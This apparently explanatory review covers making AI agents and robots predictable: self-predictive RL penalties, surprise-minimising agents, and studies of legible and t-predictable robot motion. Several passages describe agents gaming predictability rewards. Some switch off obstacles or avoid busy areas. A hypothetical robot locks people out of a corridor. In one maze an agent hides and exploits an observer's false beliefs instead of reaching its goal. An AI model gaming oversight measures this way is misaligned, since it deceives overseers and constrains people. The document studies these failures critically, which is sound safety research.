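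Reconstruction requires the code to contain enough information to rebuild the observation, which rules out a constant code. Ni and colleagues show that when the agent can observe the full state, a code that allows reconstruction also meets all the other conditions they consider, including predicting the next code and the reward. But reconstruction losses usually weight every pixel equally. If the patient takes up 1% of the image, leaving them out may add less error than getting the lighting slightly wrong. Reconstruction also conflicts with the information limit, since a camera image with people moving through it contains far more new information than the 0.3 bits per observation that RPC had in some experiments.

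A designer could instead require the code to predict a short list of things that matter to the overseer, such as the position of every person within five metres. This would take far fewer bits than rebuilding the image, and it would train the encoder to keep information about the patient. The requirement covers only what is on the list, so the code might still omit a child's toy on the floor.

An outside predictor is a separate model that doesn't use the agent's codes. It uses what a bystander could see to forecast where the robot will go, without access to the robot's next action. Changes to the robot's encoder can't lower this predictor's error unless they also change how the robot moves. Its error would also reflect the coin tosses that RPC's information cost leaves out.

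The designer then has to decide whether to include the predictor's errors in the reward. If they do, the robot has an incentive to be predictable from outside, but it may learn movements that suit this predictor and still confuse people. If they use the predictor only for testing, the robot can't adapt to it during training, but it also has no incentive to do well on the test. Even with a perfect outside predictor, the robot could lower the error by avoiding busy places or changing its surroundings.

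## Becoming predictable by avoiding or altering the world

An agent can forecast well by staying where forecasting is easy, or by changing its surroundings so that less happens in them. Agents have done both in simulation, mostly in driving tasks and small grid worlds.

### Keeping away from other cars

Eysenbach and colleagues trained RPC on two driving tasks in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The agent earned reward for driving as fast as possible without hitting other vehicles. In one task, it could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Agents with tighter bit budgets overtook fewer cars.

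In the other task, the agent had to stay in its lane, and the researchers changed the reward to (x/2000)¹⁰, where x is the distance travelled, to encourage aggressive driving. Driving 10% further multiplied this reward by about 2.6. Even so, an agent with a limit of 0.1 bits stayed more than 30 m behind the car in front. Agents used more bits per observation when they came within 15 m of another car, so staying further back used fewer bits.

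The budget could have caused this caution in two ways. The penalty makes following closely less attractive, and an agent that takes in so little information may also be unable to do it without crashing. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

The information penalty alone didn't make the agent careful. On the overtaking task, Eysenbach and colleagues found early on that the agent often crashed into other cars, so they added a penalty of 50 for crashing. They also trained for only 100,000 steps on this task and 200,000 on the other, compared with 3 million in their main experiment. Some of the caution might disappear with more training, as the model improves.

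### Slower on the highway, faster at the roundabout

Jarne Ornia and colleagues used the same simulator to test their entropy-rate penalty, whose weight is k. Their agents earned reward for keeping to a desired speed among other cars and lost reward for collisions. The comparison agents used two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, with no reward for predictability. The tables give averages, and a lower entropy rate means the model predicted the next state better.

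| Highway | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 17.51 | 20.92 | 6.51 | −0.37 |
| PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

| Roundabout | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
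| DQN | 22.53 | 26.92 | 3.09 | −0.55 |
| PPO | 29.26 | 32.92 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| k = 0.1 | 28.86 | 32.98 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| k = 0.5 | 17.99 | 23.45 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
| k = 1 | 16.83 | 22.05 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

On the highway, agents with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k = 1, they drove 10% slower than PPO agents and earned less reward per step, but more per episode because their episodes lasted longer. Longer episodes suggest fewer crashes, since an episode ends when the car crashes or time runs out, according to the Farama Foundation, which publishes the simulator's code. The code can also be set to end an episode when the car leaves the road.

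At the roundabout, the same penalty had the opposite effect on speed. Agents with k = 1 drove 35% faster than PPO and hardly varied their speed. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout is the main source of complexity, so the agents crossed it as fast as they could. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics* (2023), plotted the driving agents' paths in two dimensions and found that the paths of agents with k = 0.5 were more regular than PPO's.

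But the fast agents probably crashed more. They earned 42% less reward than PPO, and their episodes were a third shorter. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env*, an episode ends before the time limit only if the car crashes, not when it leaves the roundabout.

Episode lengths also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.7 steps around the mean of 22. If the limit were 40 steps, for example, these figures would fit a mix in which about half the episodes ended in a crash after roughly five steps and the rest ran to the end. This is an inference, because Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't report collisions, and their episodes seem to have run longer than the simulator's default of 11 seconds.

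An overseer therefore can't assume that rewarding predictability makes a car drive cautiously. The reward led to slower driving where speed and overtaking created uncertainty, and to faster driving where the car could leave the place that created it. A car that never slows down at a roundabout is also easy to predict, but other drivers have to get out of its way.

### Switching off the obstacles

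Jarne Ornia and colleagues also built two grid-world tasks inspired by robots that work near people. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, or toggle a switch. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for colliding or falling into lava.

In one task, obstacles move between the robot and the goal, and the robot can turn them off with a switch. Using the switch reduces the reward for reaching the goal to 0.95. PPO agents did not learn to use the switch and tried to steer around the obstacles. Agents with the entropy-rate penalty consistently turned the obstacles off and then crossed freely.

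This may have been a good decision even without the penalty. If an agent leaves the obstacles on, collides in a fraction p of episodes and reaches the goal in all the others, it earns 1 − 2p on average, which is less than 0.95 once p exceeds 2.5%.

In the other task, much of the floor is slippery, but a dry path goes around it. On the slippery part, the robot has a 35% chance of spinning to face a random direction. Whether it spins adds about 0.93 bits of uncertainty, and the new direction adds more. PPO agents drove across the slippery floor, while agents with the penalty took the dry path and followed almost the same route every time.

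The randomness in these experiments was real, so the entropy-rate penalty worked as intended and made the agents easier to predict with little downside. Turning off an obstacle in a grid world is also harmless, but using a switch to lock a door so that a person stays out of the agent's way would not be.

### Whose movements count

The penalty covers everything in the state, including the positions of obstacles and other cars. If we split the next state into the robot's part and everyone else's, the uncertainty splits too:

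H(robot′, others′ | s) = H(robot′ | s) + H(others′ | s, robot′)

A passer-by who wants to know what the robot will do cares about the first term, but the agent can also reduce its penalty by lowering the second.

Suppose the corridor robot always keeps right, and a person ahead steps left or right with equal probability. Anyone can predict the robot, so the first term is zero, but the person's movement adds 1 bit. If the robot shuts the person out of the corridor, the measured entropy rate falls to zero, although the robot is no easier to predict than before.

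If the robot's encoding of its observations tracks other people, RPC's information penalty can include their movements in the same way. But the robot might instead save those bits by leaving people out of the encoding.

### Seeking familiar states

Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, or SMiRL, rewards an agent directly for keeping its circumstances familiar. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, give the agent this reward at each step:

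r(sₜ) = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

Here pₜ₋₁ is a model of how often the agent has been in each state so far in the episode. If a robot has spent eight of its last ten steps in a storeroom and two in the corridor, another step in the storeroom earns a reward of about −0.3 and a step in the corridor earns about −2.3, using base-2 logarithms. The model then updates, so a new place becomes familiar if the robot stays there. The policy receives the model's parameters as an input, so it can plan for this change.

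In a static environment, the agent can maximise this reward by doing very little. Berseth and colleagues were interested in unstable environments, where disruptive things happen unless the agent acts. They give the example of a robot that builds a shelter to escape changing weather. The robot encounters unfamiliar states at first as it builds, but conditions inside the shelter are more predictable than those outside.

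The shelter was an illustration, but trained agents behaved similarly. SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without any task reward, because a nearly empty board stays familiar while a growing pile of blocks keeps changing. Simulated humanoids learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff, and agents in the video game Doom learned to dodge fireballs and shoot enemies.

In another game, enemies chase the agent through a house with one safe room that they can't enter. Its doors are in different places each time, so looking for them increases surprise at first. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the room. With a bonus for exploration, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early for much less later. An agent that avoids surprise may therefore take several unfamiliar steps to reach a predictable place, and an overseer who saw only those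 steps could misjudge what it was doing.

SMiRL and the entropy-rate method measure different things. Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that alternates between two states, A and B, but occasionally stays in A for an extra step. If it stays in A with probability 0.01, the current state almost determines the next one, so its entropy rate is only about 0.04 bits per step and the entropy-rate method would hardly penalise it. But the agent spends about half its time in each state, so the entropy of the states it visits is about 1 bit, and SMiRL would penalise it heavily.

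Once an agent has settled into a stable pattern, a low state entropy guarantees a low entropy rate, because knowing the current state never increases the average uncertainty about the next one. But a delivery robot that visits 16 rooms equally often in a fixed order has a state entropy of 4 bits and an entropy rate of zero. SMiRL would encourage this robot to visit fewer rooms, although its route is already easy to learn.

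Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that they want their agents to behave predictably and "not simply avoid unknown and changing environment regions". The objectives differ, but their agents still avoided the slippery floor and hurried through the roundabout. When the uncertainty is concentrated in one place, both methods reward an agent for leaving that place.

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies SMiRL to transactive control, which uses prices to steer electricity demand. It adds SMiRL's reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to an energy reward. In simulation, energy use became more consistent than with PPO alone. Steady demand is usually good for a power grid, but with real customers the system would achieve it by influencing when people use electricity, which would make the people themselves more predictable.

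### People as a source of surprise

A robot that works around people could have the same incentive to avoid or constrain them. The argument has four premises:

- The robot's penalty includes surprise caused by people.
- Even after training, its model predicts people worse than it predicts most other things.
- The robot has some way to meet fewer people or to limit what they can do.
- Using it saves more in penalties than it costs in task reward.

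If all four conditions hold, training will favour avoiding or constraining people. This requires no hostility towards them, because the robot would be treating people as it treats a slippery floor, as something that makes its own behaviour harder to predict.

The experiments support the first premise for cars and obstacles, but none involved people. In the default roundabout code, each of the other four cars picks one of three exits at random, so its choice carries about 1.6 bits of uncertainty before it sets off. Real people are often more regular than this. A hospital robot might learn a nurse's daily round very well but still be poor at predicting a child or a patient on crutches. It would then have the strongest incentive to avoid the people who most need help, and they might get slower service as a result.

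There is less evidence for the third premise. The agents that constrained something used tools the designers had provided, such as the switch in the grid world and the weapon in Doom. These experiments don't show an agent inventing its own way to restrict others. But real buildings contain doors, lifts and booking systems that a robot may need access to for its ordinary work.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the penalty's weight. At the roundabout, reward and entropy rate were almost the same as PPO's with k = 0.1, while k = 0.5 cut the reward by 39%. In RPC's second driving task, the tight budget led the agent to keep its distance despite a reward for aggressive driving. So a preference for predictable situations can outweigh the task reward, at least in simulation.

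### Outweighing the incentive

Designers could change the reward so that an agent gains nothing from avoidance or constraint. Eysenbach and colleagues did something similar when they added the crash penalty. Berseth and colleagues found that when they added SMiRL's reward to the reward for walking, the agent learned faster and fell less often. They expect this to help when the task involves avoiding unpredictable situations such as falls. But a robot that serves people has to enter unpredictable situations to do its job, so its task reward would conflict with SMiRL's.

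Suppose the corridor robot has three ways to make a delivery. It can drive past people, take an empty service tunnel, or lock the corridor door first. The numbers in this table are invented, and they are for a robot whose code keeps track of people. The last row adds a penalty of 2 for locking the door.

| Option | Task reward | Bits | Total at 0.01 per bit | Total at 0.05 per bit | Total at 0.15 per bit |
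|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past people | 10 | 12 | 9.88 | 9.40 | 8.20 |
| Take the tunnel | 9 | 2 | 8.98 | 8.90 | 8.70 |
| Lock the door | 9.8 | 1 | 9.79 | 9.75 | 9.65 |
| Lock the door, with penalty | 7.8 | 1 | 7.79 | 7.75 | 7.65 |

Without the penalty, the robot locks the door at either of the two higher weights per bit. With the penalty, it drives past people at 0.05 per bit but takes the tunnel at 0.15. The penalty stops the robot from locking people out, but doesn't stop it from avoiding them. That would take a lower weight per bit or a reward for being where people need it.

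Penalties are less reliable when the designer sets a bit budget, as in RPC, instead of a fixed weight on each bit. If the budget is 1.5 bits per trip, the tunnel uses too many bits to be the robot's only route. With these three options, the robot can meet the budget only by locking the door on at least half its trips, however large the penalty for locking it. RPC would keep raising the weight on each bit until the robot met the budget. If the robot could also cancel trips, a large enough penalty for locking the door would lead it to cancel trips instead. A designer who sets a tight budget therefore needs to check that the robot can meet it in an acceptable way.

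Changing what counts as surprise may be better. Berseth and colleagues point out that the state representation strongly influences what a surprise-minimising agent does, because including or omitting some observations changes what surprises it. A designer could let the policy see people but leave their positions out of the surprise measure.

Another option is to make people familiar to the agent from the start. In one version of the walking task, Berseth and colleagues filled SMiRL's model with eight recordings of walking before training, which further reduced falls. Recordings of a busy corridor might similarly make crowds familiar, although nobody seems to have tested this.

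The equivalent change to the entropy-rate method would be to penalise only uncertainty about the robot's own next position. This would remove the direct reward for keeping people still. It works best for forecasts one step ahead, when the robot's position depends mostly on its current speed and action. Over ten seconds, the robot's path also depends on whom it has to steer around, so the path would again be easier to predict in an empty corridor.

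## How people predict a robot: predictable, legible and t-predictable motion

Designing a robot that people can predict requires an account of how people make predictions. Self-predictable training doesn't supply one, because it scores behaviour with the agent's own model. Researchers who study how people and robots work together use an observer model, which describes mathematically how a person predicts an agent or infers its goal. They can use this model to work out which movements people should find easy to predict, then test those results in experiments.

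### Expecting roughly efficient action

Most observer models assume that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action, and have found that even infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its apparent goal. People don't expect perfect efficiency, though, so the models treat wasteful plans as unlikely instead of impossible:

P(plan | goal) = exp(−β · cost of plan) / total

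The total adds up the same expression for every plan that reaches the goal, so the probabilities sum to one. The cost could be distance, time or anything else the observer expects the robot to keep low. The number β sets how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. If β is zero, the observer considers all plans equally likely, and if it is very large, the observer expects only the lowest-cost plan. With β at 0.2 per centimetre, an arm movement 10 cm longer than another is about a seventh as likely.

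### From goal to motion, and from motion to goal

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and easily. They argued that the two properties often conflict, whereas earlier work had often treated legibility as a result of predictability.

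Predictability follows directly from the formula above. The most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost, and other paths become exponentially less predictable as their cost rises. For legibility, we need Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a path given a goal into the probability of a goal given a path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive an approximation that we can write as

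P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) · exp(−β · detour)

The detour is the extra cost of reaching that goal by way of the robot's present position, compared with going there directly from the start. A path's legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with earlier moments counting for more:

legibility = Σ f(t) · P(true goal | path up to t) / Σ f(t)

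Here f(t) is a weight that shrinks as time passes, because information about the goal is most useful early on.

### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of two cups, one 10 cm to the left of centre and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, and the observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely targets. The cost is distance, and β is 0.2 per centimetre.

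The straight path to the right-hand cup is 41.2 cm long, and halfway along it the hand is 5 cm to the right of centre. The detour is zero if the robot is reaching for the right-hand cup and 4.4 cm if it is reaching for the left-hand one. Since exp(−0.2 × 4.4) is about 0.42, the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1/(1 + 0.42), or 71%.

A curved path could first swing out to the right. We can approximate it with two straight pieces that meet 15 cm to the right of centre, halfway to the cups, for a total length of 45.6 cm. At the bend, the detour is 4.4 cm for the right-hand cup and 15.8 cm for the left-hand one, so the belief in the right-hand cup is already 91%. The table shows how the belief grows along each path.

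| Distance forward | Belief in the right-hand cup, straight path | Belief in the right-hand cup, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 58% | 72% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 95% |

If we weight the last three rows 3, 2 and 1, the curved path is more legible, with a score of 0.82 against 0.67 for the straight one. But it is less predictable, because an observer who already knows which cup the robot wants would consider the straight path 2.4 times as likely.

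How much a curve helps depends on the scene. If the cups were a metre apart, even the straight path would soon make the goal clear. If there were three cups in a row and the robot's goal were the middle one, any swing to the side would suggest the wrong cup, so the straight path would be both the most legible and the most predictable.

### Testing the model on people

In an experiment from Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 paper, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a reach towards one of two nearby objects. The one reaching was a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head was cropped out to hide their gaze. For each of these, the researchers made one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility.

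In the test of predictability, participants were told the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. The path designed to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher on average than the one designed to be legible. In the test of legibility, other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored nothing. The legible path averaged 6.75 and the predictable one 5.73, while guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

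The legible path worked better for all three characters, but the predictable path matched expectations better only for the dot and the person. (For the person, the paper prints a p-value of 0.28 but calls the result significant, so the figure is probably a misprint.) For HERB, people found the curved path at least as predictable as the straight one.

To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object. All five described different movements. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it went straight, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The formula may still describe how these people reason, but each of them expected the robot to minimise something different. A robot that minimises distance will be predictable only to people who expect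 it to do so, and people may not expect that of an unfamiliar machine.

### When legibility goes too far

The observer model breaks down when a robot exaggerates its motion too much in order to be legible. In the cup example, suppose the hand swings two metres to the right. This is a huge detour for either cup, but it is about 20 cm longer for the left-hand cup, so the probability the model assigns to the right-hand cup rises to 98%. A real person would more likely conclude that the arm was broken, but the model includes only two explanations for the motion, the left-hand cup and the right-hand cup.

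In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited the robot's exaggeration by capping the cost of its path. They call the permitted range a trust region, because the observer model is reliable only inside it. The 2014 paper reports a test of seven caps with the simulated dot, using data from 297 people. Legibility rose as the cap increased from the minimum to 40, in the units of their cost function, and then levelled off. It didn't fall significantly at the highest cap, 320, although the researchers had expected it to.

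The measure may have hidden the problem, because at the highest cap people tended either to stop the video almost at once or to wait until the end, so their answers revealed little about the middle of the movement. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people the first half of each path and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. Confidence, counted as negative for wrong guesses, was higher with a cap of 40 than with no exaggeration or a cap of 320. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more likely to believe the robot was heading for neither object.

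### Making tea with a robot

In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders alongside a real two-armed robot, rather than watch videos of one, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Participants could start early if they could tell which cup the robot was reaching for.

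Each participant worked with three kinds of motion. Predictable and legible motion came from the formulas above. "Functional" motion came from a standard planner that searches randomly for a collision-free path. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible one, so the experiment probably makes such planners look worse than they usually are.

The main comparison used two cups close together. Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were much slower with functional motion than with either of the others. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

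People guessed the robot's goal earlier with legible motion, but they didn't clearly finish the whole task sooner. Total time was lower for 15 of the 18 participants, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some people worked out the right cup early and then kept looking back at the robot to check. An overseer might do the same, in which case legible motion would help them guess earlier but not act earlier.

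When participants rated how predictable each motion was, they unexpectedly tended to rate the legible motion higher than the predictable one, and some described the straight path as inefficient. Ratings of legibility and predictability were strongly correlated (0.91). The researchers suggest that people rationalised, deciding afterwards that they had expected the motion that was easiest to work with. When 16 other people watched videos without having to coordinate with the robot, they chose the predictable motion as the better match about 70% of the time.

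### Letting the first actions reveal the rest

In many jobs the goal is obvious and people need to know how the robot will go about it. Everyone on a ward may know that the delivery robot has to visit five rooms, but not in what order. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if someone who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the remaining ones. Its t-predictability is the probability of inferring them correctly:

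P(remaining actions | goal, first t actions) = exp(−β · cost of remaining actions) / total

The total now covers every way to finish the task from where the robot is after t actions. If t is zero, this is ordinary predictability. Legible motion conveys a goal fixed in advance, but a t-predictable planner can choose both the first t actions and the ending they convey.

In the paper's main example, a robot must visit five numbered targets. The shortest route starts at target 5. The next stop is obviously target 4, but the order of 1, 2 and 3 remains unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, people can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

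As an invented example, suppose the three shortest ways to finish after target 5 are 14, 14.2 and 14.5 metres long. If β is 1 per metre and we ignore longer routes, an observer gives the shortest one a probability of only 41%. If the three shortest ways to finish after target 1 are 16, 19 and 20 metres long, the shortest gets 94%. The robot travels further in the second case, but its route is much easier to guess.

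The formula leaves out the cost of the first t actions because the observer has already seen them. A t-predictable planner will therefore accept any first t actions, however wasteful, if they make the rest slightly easier to predict. Fisac and colleagues point out that a robot choosing between two passages would similarly take the narrower one, because there are fewer good ways through it. In a hospital, that could bring the robot uncomfortably close to people.

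### Two tests of t-predictability

Fisac and colleagues recruited 242 people for an online study and excluded 42 who failed attention checks. The remaining 200 watched three simulated robots, which planned for t = 0, 1 or 2, in layouts with five or six targets. Each participant saw the robots visit zero, one or two targets and then predicted the order of the rest.

People generally predicted best when the number of targets they saw matched the robot's t. The exception was after two targets, when they did not predict the 2-predictable robot significantly better than the 1-predictable one. Across layouts and conditions, the model's probability of a correct prediction correlated with people's success rate at 0.87.

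This strongly supports the observer model in a simple setting, where distance is the only sensible thing to minimise and participants had practised finding short routes themselves. However, the researchers chose layouts in which the model predicted that t would matter a lot, which tends to raise a correlation. A high correlation also shows only that the model identifies which routes are harder to predict, not that its probabilities are accurate. The correlation would be perfect even if people succeeded exactly half as often as the model predicted on every layout.

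Participants didn't always prefer the robot they predicted most accurately. Those who saw two targets liked the 1-predictable robot at least as much as the 2-predictable one, whose odd first moves confused or annoyed them. One participant who saw fewer than two targets wrote that the 2-predictable robot "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Fisac and colleagues expect a weighted mix of different values of t to work best in practice.

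They then ran an in-person study with 14 people. A wheeled robot visited five power sources projected onto the floor, and each participant used a smartphone to steer a toy robot, which had to jam the sensors at the last three sources before the wheeled robot reached them. To do this, participants had to guess the order of its visits. They succeeded more often when the wheeled robot was 1-predictable than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the 1-predictable robot.

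### Explicable behaviour

Researchers also call behaviour explicable when it fits what an observer believes about the robot. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) measure explicability by the distance between a plan and the closest one the observer would expect. In one example, a robot avoids the direct route because its protruding arm might hit a wall. Someone who doesn't know about the arm will find the detour inexplicable, even if they can easily predict where the robot will go next.

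A plan can also be explicable without being predictable. If several routes are equally short, any of them would seem reasonable, but the observer can't tell which one the robot will take. The table compares the four terms.

| Term | What the observer knows | What the behaviour makes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The goal | Predicting the whole motion |
| Legible | The motion so far | Inferring the goal |
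| t-predictable | The goal and the first t actions | Predicting the remaining actions |
| Explicable | The plan, and some beliefs about the robot | Recognising the plan as reasonable |

A designer can make the detour explicable by telling people about the arm. This may take less effort than making the robot move as they expect, and may be safer if the expected route would damage the wall.

### Observers who see only part of the motion

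The models so far assume that the observer sees everything the robot does, but an overseer with a few corridor cameras sees much less. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, study agents that plan using information about what their observer can see. The simulated observer assumes roughly efficient behaviour, as in the earlier models, and uses each observation to update its belief about where the agent is and what it will do.

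In a maze with a single row of visible squares, an agent rewarded for legibility went to the visible square that best indicated its goal. It left and came back several times to strengthen the observer's belief, then went on to the goal. In another maze, where the observer had only a 50% chance of seeing the agent in a visible square, the agent took a longer route with more visible squares.

Lepers and colleagues also rewarded agents for predictability one step at a time. The observer bets on the most likely next position or action, and the agent loses reward when the bet is wrong. When the bets were on positions, the agent caused about 2.5 wrong bets per run, compared with 8.4 for an agent that simply took the shortest route. (These totals count later errors slightly less.)

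When the bets were on actions, the agent went to a hidden part of the maze and kept choosing "down". The observer predicted "down" correctly each time, but only because it believed the agent was somewhere else. The agent therefore earned its reward without ever reaching the goal. Adding a small penalty for each move fixed the problem in this maze, but the example shows that a reward based on an observer's predictions can also be exploited if the observer can predict correctly from false beliefs. No people took part in these experiments, and a human observer might have become suspicious when the agent failed to arrive.

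### Learning to move legibly

Researchers have recently trained neural networks to produce legible motion, which avoids solving a new optimisation problem for every movement. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a system with an adjustable setting that makes motion as legible as possible at 1, predictable at 0, and deliberately ambiguous at −1. The system uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path. At the most legible setting, it roughly matched an earlier method that can produce only highly legible paths.

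In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026), the robot exaggerates its motion if another possible goal lies within an ellipse around its route, and otherwise takes an efficient path. In a navigation task with an ambiguous goal, the robot stayed further from the wrong goal than an ordinary diffusion policy did, but its efficiency score was 0.47, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary policy. When the goal was clear, it scored 0.85 and the ordinary policy scored 0.61. It reached the goal more than 98% of the time.

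Neither system has been tested with human observers. Both evaluations measure legibility partly by the robot's distance from the wrong goal, which keeps rising as the robot swings further away. The same weakness led Dragan and Srinivasa to cap the cost, although here the training examples probably prevent extreme motions.

Some evidence comes from people using shared control, where a person and a robot steer an arm together and the robot must infer the person's goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot's motion shows which goal it has inferred, so users know when they can stop steering. Users handed over control earlier, and their effort fell by 27% with a physical robot and by 47% in simulation.

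The information a robot's motion should convey depends on who is watching. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) distinguishes between a hallway robot that makes its destination legible and one that makes legible which side it will pass on. Someone about to pass the robot mostly needs to know the side, and one movement may not be able to convey both the side and the destination.

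### Does legibility help people correct a robot?

An overseer also has to decide when to step in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could grab the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was about to make a mistake. Each watched 64 placements by a robot that would succeed either 75% or 25% of the time if left alone. Its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading. Participants believed the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following a fixed script.

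Legible motion had no significant effect on how well people judged whether the robot needed correcting, although the researchers had expected it to help. It didn't clearly lead to earlier corrections either. With the more competent robot, people stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable.

With only ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The type of mistake may also matter. In half of the planned failures, the robot went for a hole of the wrong colour, which legible motion should reveal early. In the other half, it put the shape down near the right hole instead of in it. A movement that clearly signals the right hole does little to warn an overseer that the robot will miss it by a few centimetres.

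Competence had a clearer effect, but its direction is uncertain. According to the paper, people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 2.0% of the incompetent robot's successful trials and 9.8% of the competent robot's. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

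These rates don't fit the paper's other figures. In 100 trials, the incompetent robot would have 75 planned failures, and people would miss about 8 of them and leave alone about 24 of the 25 successes. Failures would then make up about a quarter of the trials that people left alone, but the paper reports 4%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7%. The figures roughly agree if we swap the labels "competent" and "incompetent" on both the rates and the reported percentages. The calculation then gives about 4% for the competent robot and 9% for the incompetent one, compared with the reported 4% and 7%.

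The most likely explanation is that the labels were reversed somewhere in the analysis. If so, the original predictions were right, and people missed about one in nine of the competent robot's failures because they trusted it. This would matter for oversight because people are most likely to leave a robot running with little supervision when it usually succeeds. The finding about legibility doesn't depend on which robot was which.

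## Does behaviour the agent can predict become easier for people to anticipate?

Self-predictable training might make an agent easier for people to anticipate, even though it does not use their expectations, because behaviour regular enough for a model to learn may also be regular enough for people to learn.

### The case for yes

The argument has four premises:

1. Rewarding an agent for predicting itself makes its behaviour more regular.
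2. People can see the regularity.
3. They can learn it in the time they have.
4. Until they have learned it, their ordinary expectations don't lead them far astray.

Simulations support the first premise, at least for some methods and tasks. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that an agent with minimum entropy repeats the same path, so anyone with a record of its past could predict it without error.

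Behaviour with fewer variants also takes less time to learn. If a delivery robot picks one of 16 routes at random for each trip, a nurse has to watch about 54 trips on average to see them all. With two routes, the average is three trips.

Cautious driving like that of RPC's agents should also help, because it gives other drivers fewer manoeuvres to anticipate and more time to recover from a wrong guess. If two cars are closing at 10 m/s, a 30 m gap gives three seconds to react, and a 10 m gap gives one.

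### What the agent's model has that people lack

The agent's model uses the agent's internal code and is given the action before its result, while a person in the corridor has neither. This kind of inside information matters even when the predictor is a machine. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compares two ways for a program to forecast what an agent will do. Simulating the agent in a world model worked well when the world model was accurate, but less reliably when it wasn't. Reading the agent's internal state was most useful when the agent made explicit plans that the program could read.

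The model is also trained on far more of the agent's behaviour than a passer-by would see. At ten steps a second, the training in RPC's main experiments amounts to about 83 hours of continuous experience. Training also changes the policy to make it easier for the model to predict, but makes no such adjustment for passers-by, so people have to do all the adapting themselves.

People may also forecast behaviour at a different level of detail from the agent. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) asked 22 people to predict a simulated car's next three actions, and compared their answers with two learned models. One sorts motion into a few broad patterns, such as merging left or right, and the other learns more precise codes. The researchers expected the broad patterns to match people's predictions better. If that is right, an agent could lower its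 prediction error in ways nobody would notice, for example by making each wheel movement smoother while changing lanes as erratically as before.

You and colleagues compared the gaits of trained agents on Walker Walk. The RPC agent walked well, but in their view its movements did not follow a clear, repetitive pattern. This is weak evidence because they were judging a rival method by eye, but it suggests that predictable codes needn't produce visibly regular movement.

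### Expecting the obvious plan

People who haven't learned an agent's habits expect it to be efficient. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that mathematical accounts of predictability often assume the observer and the robot measure efficiency the same way. A self-predictable agent is also penalised for surprise under its own model, and an observer can't see that penalty. For example, the grid-world agents that walked around a slippery floor would puzzle anyone who didn't know the floor was slippery.

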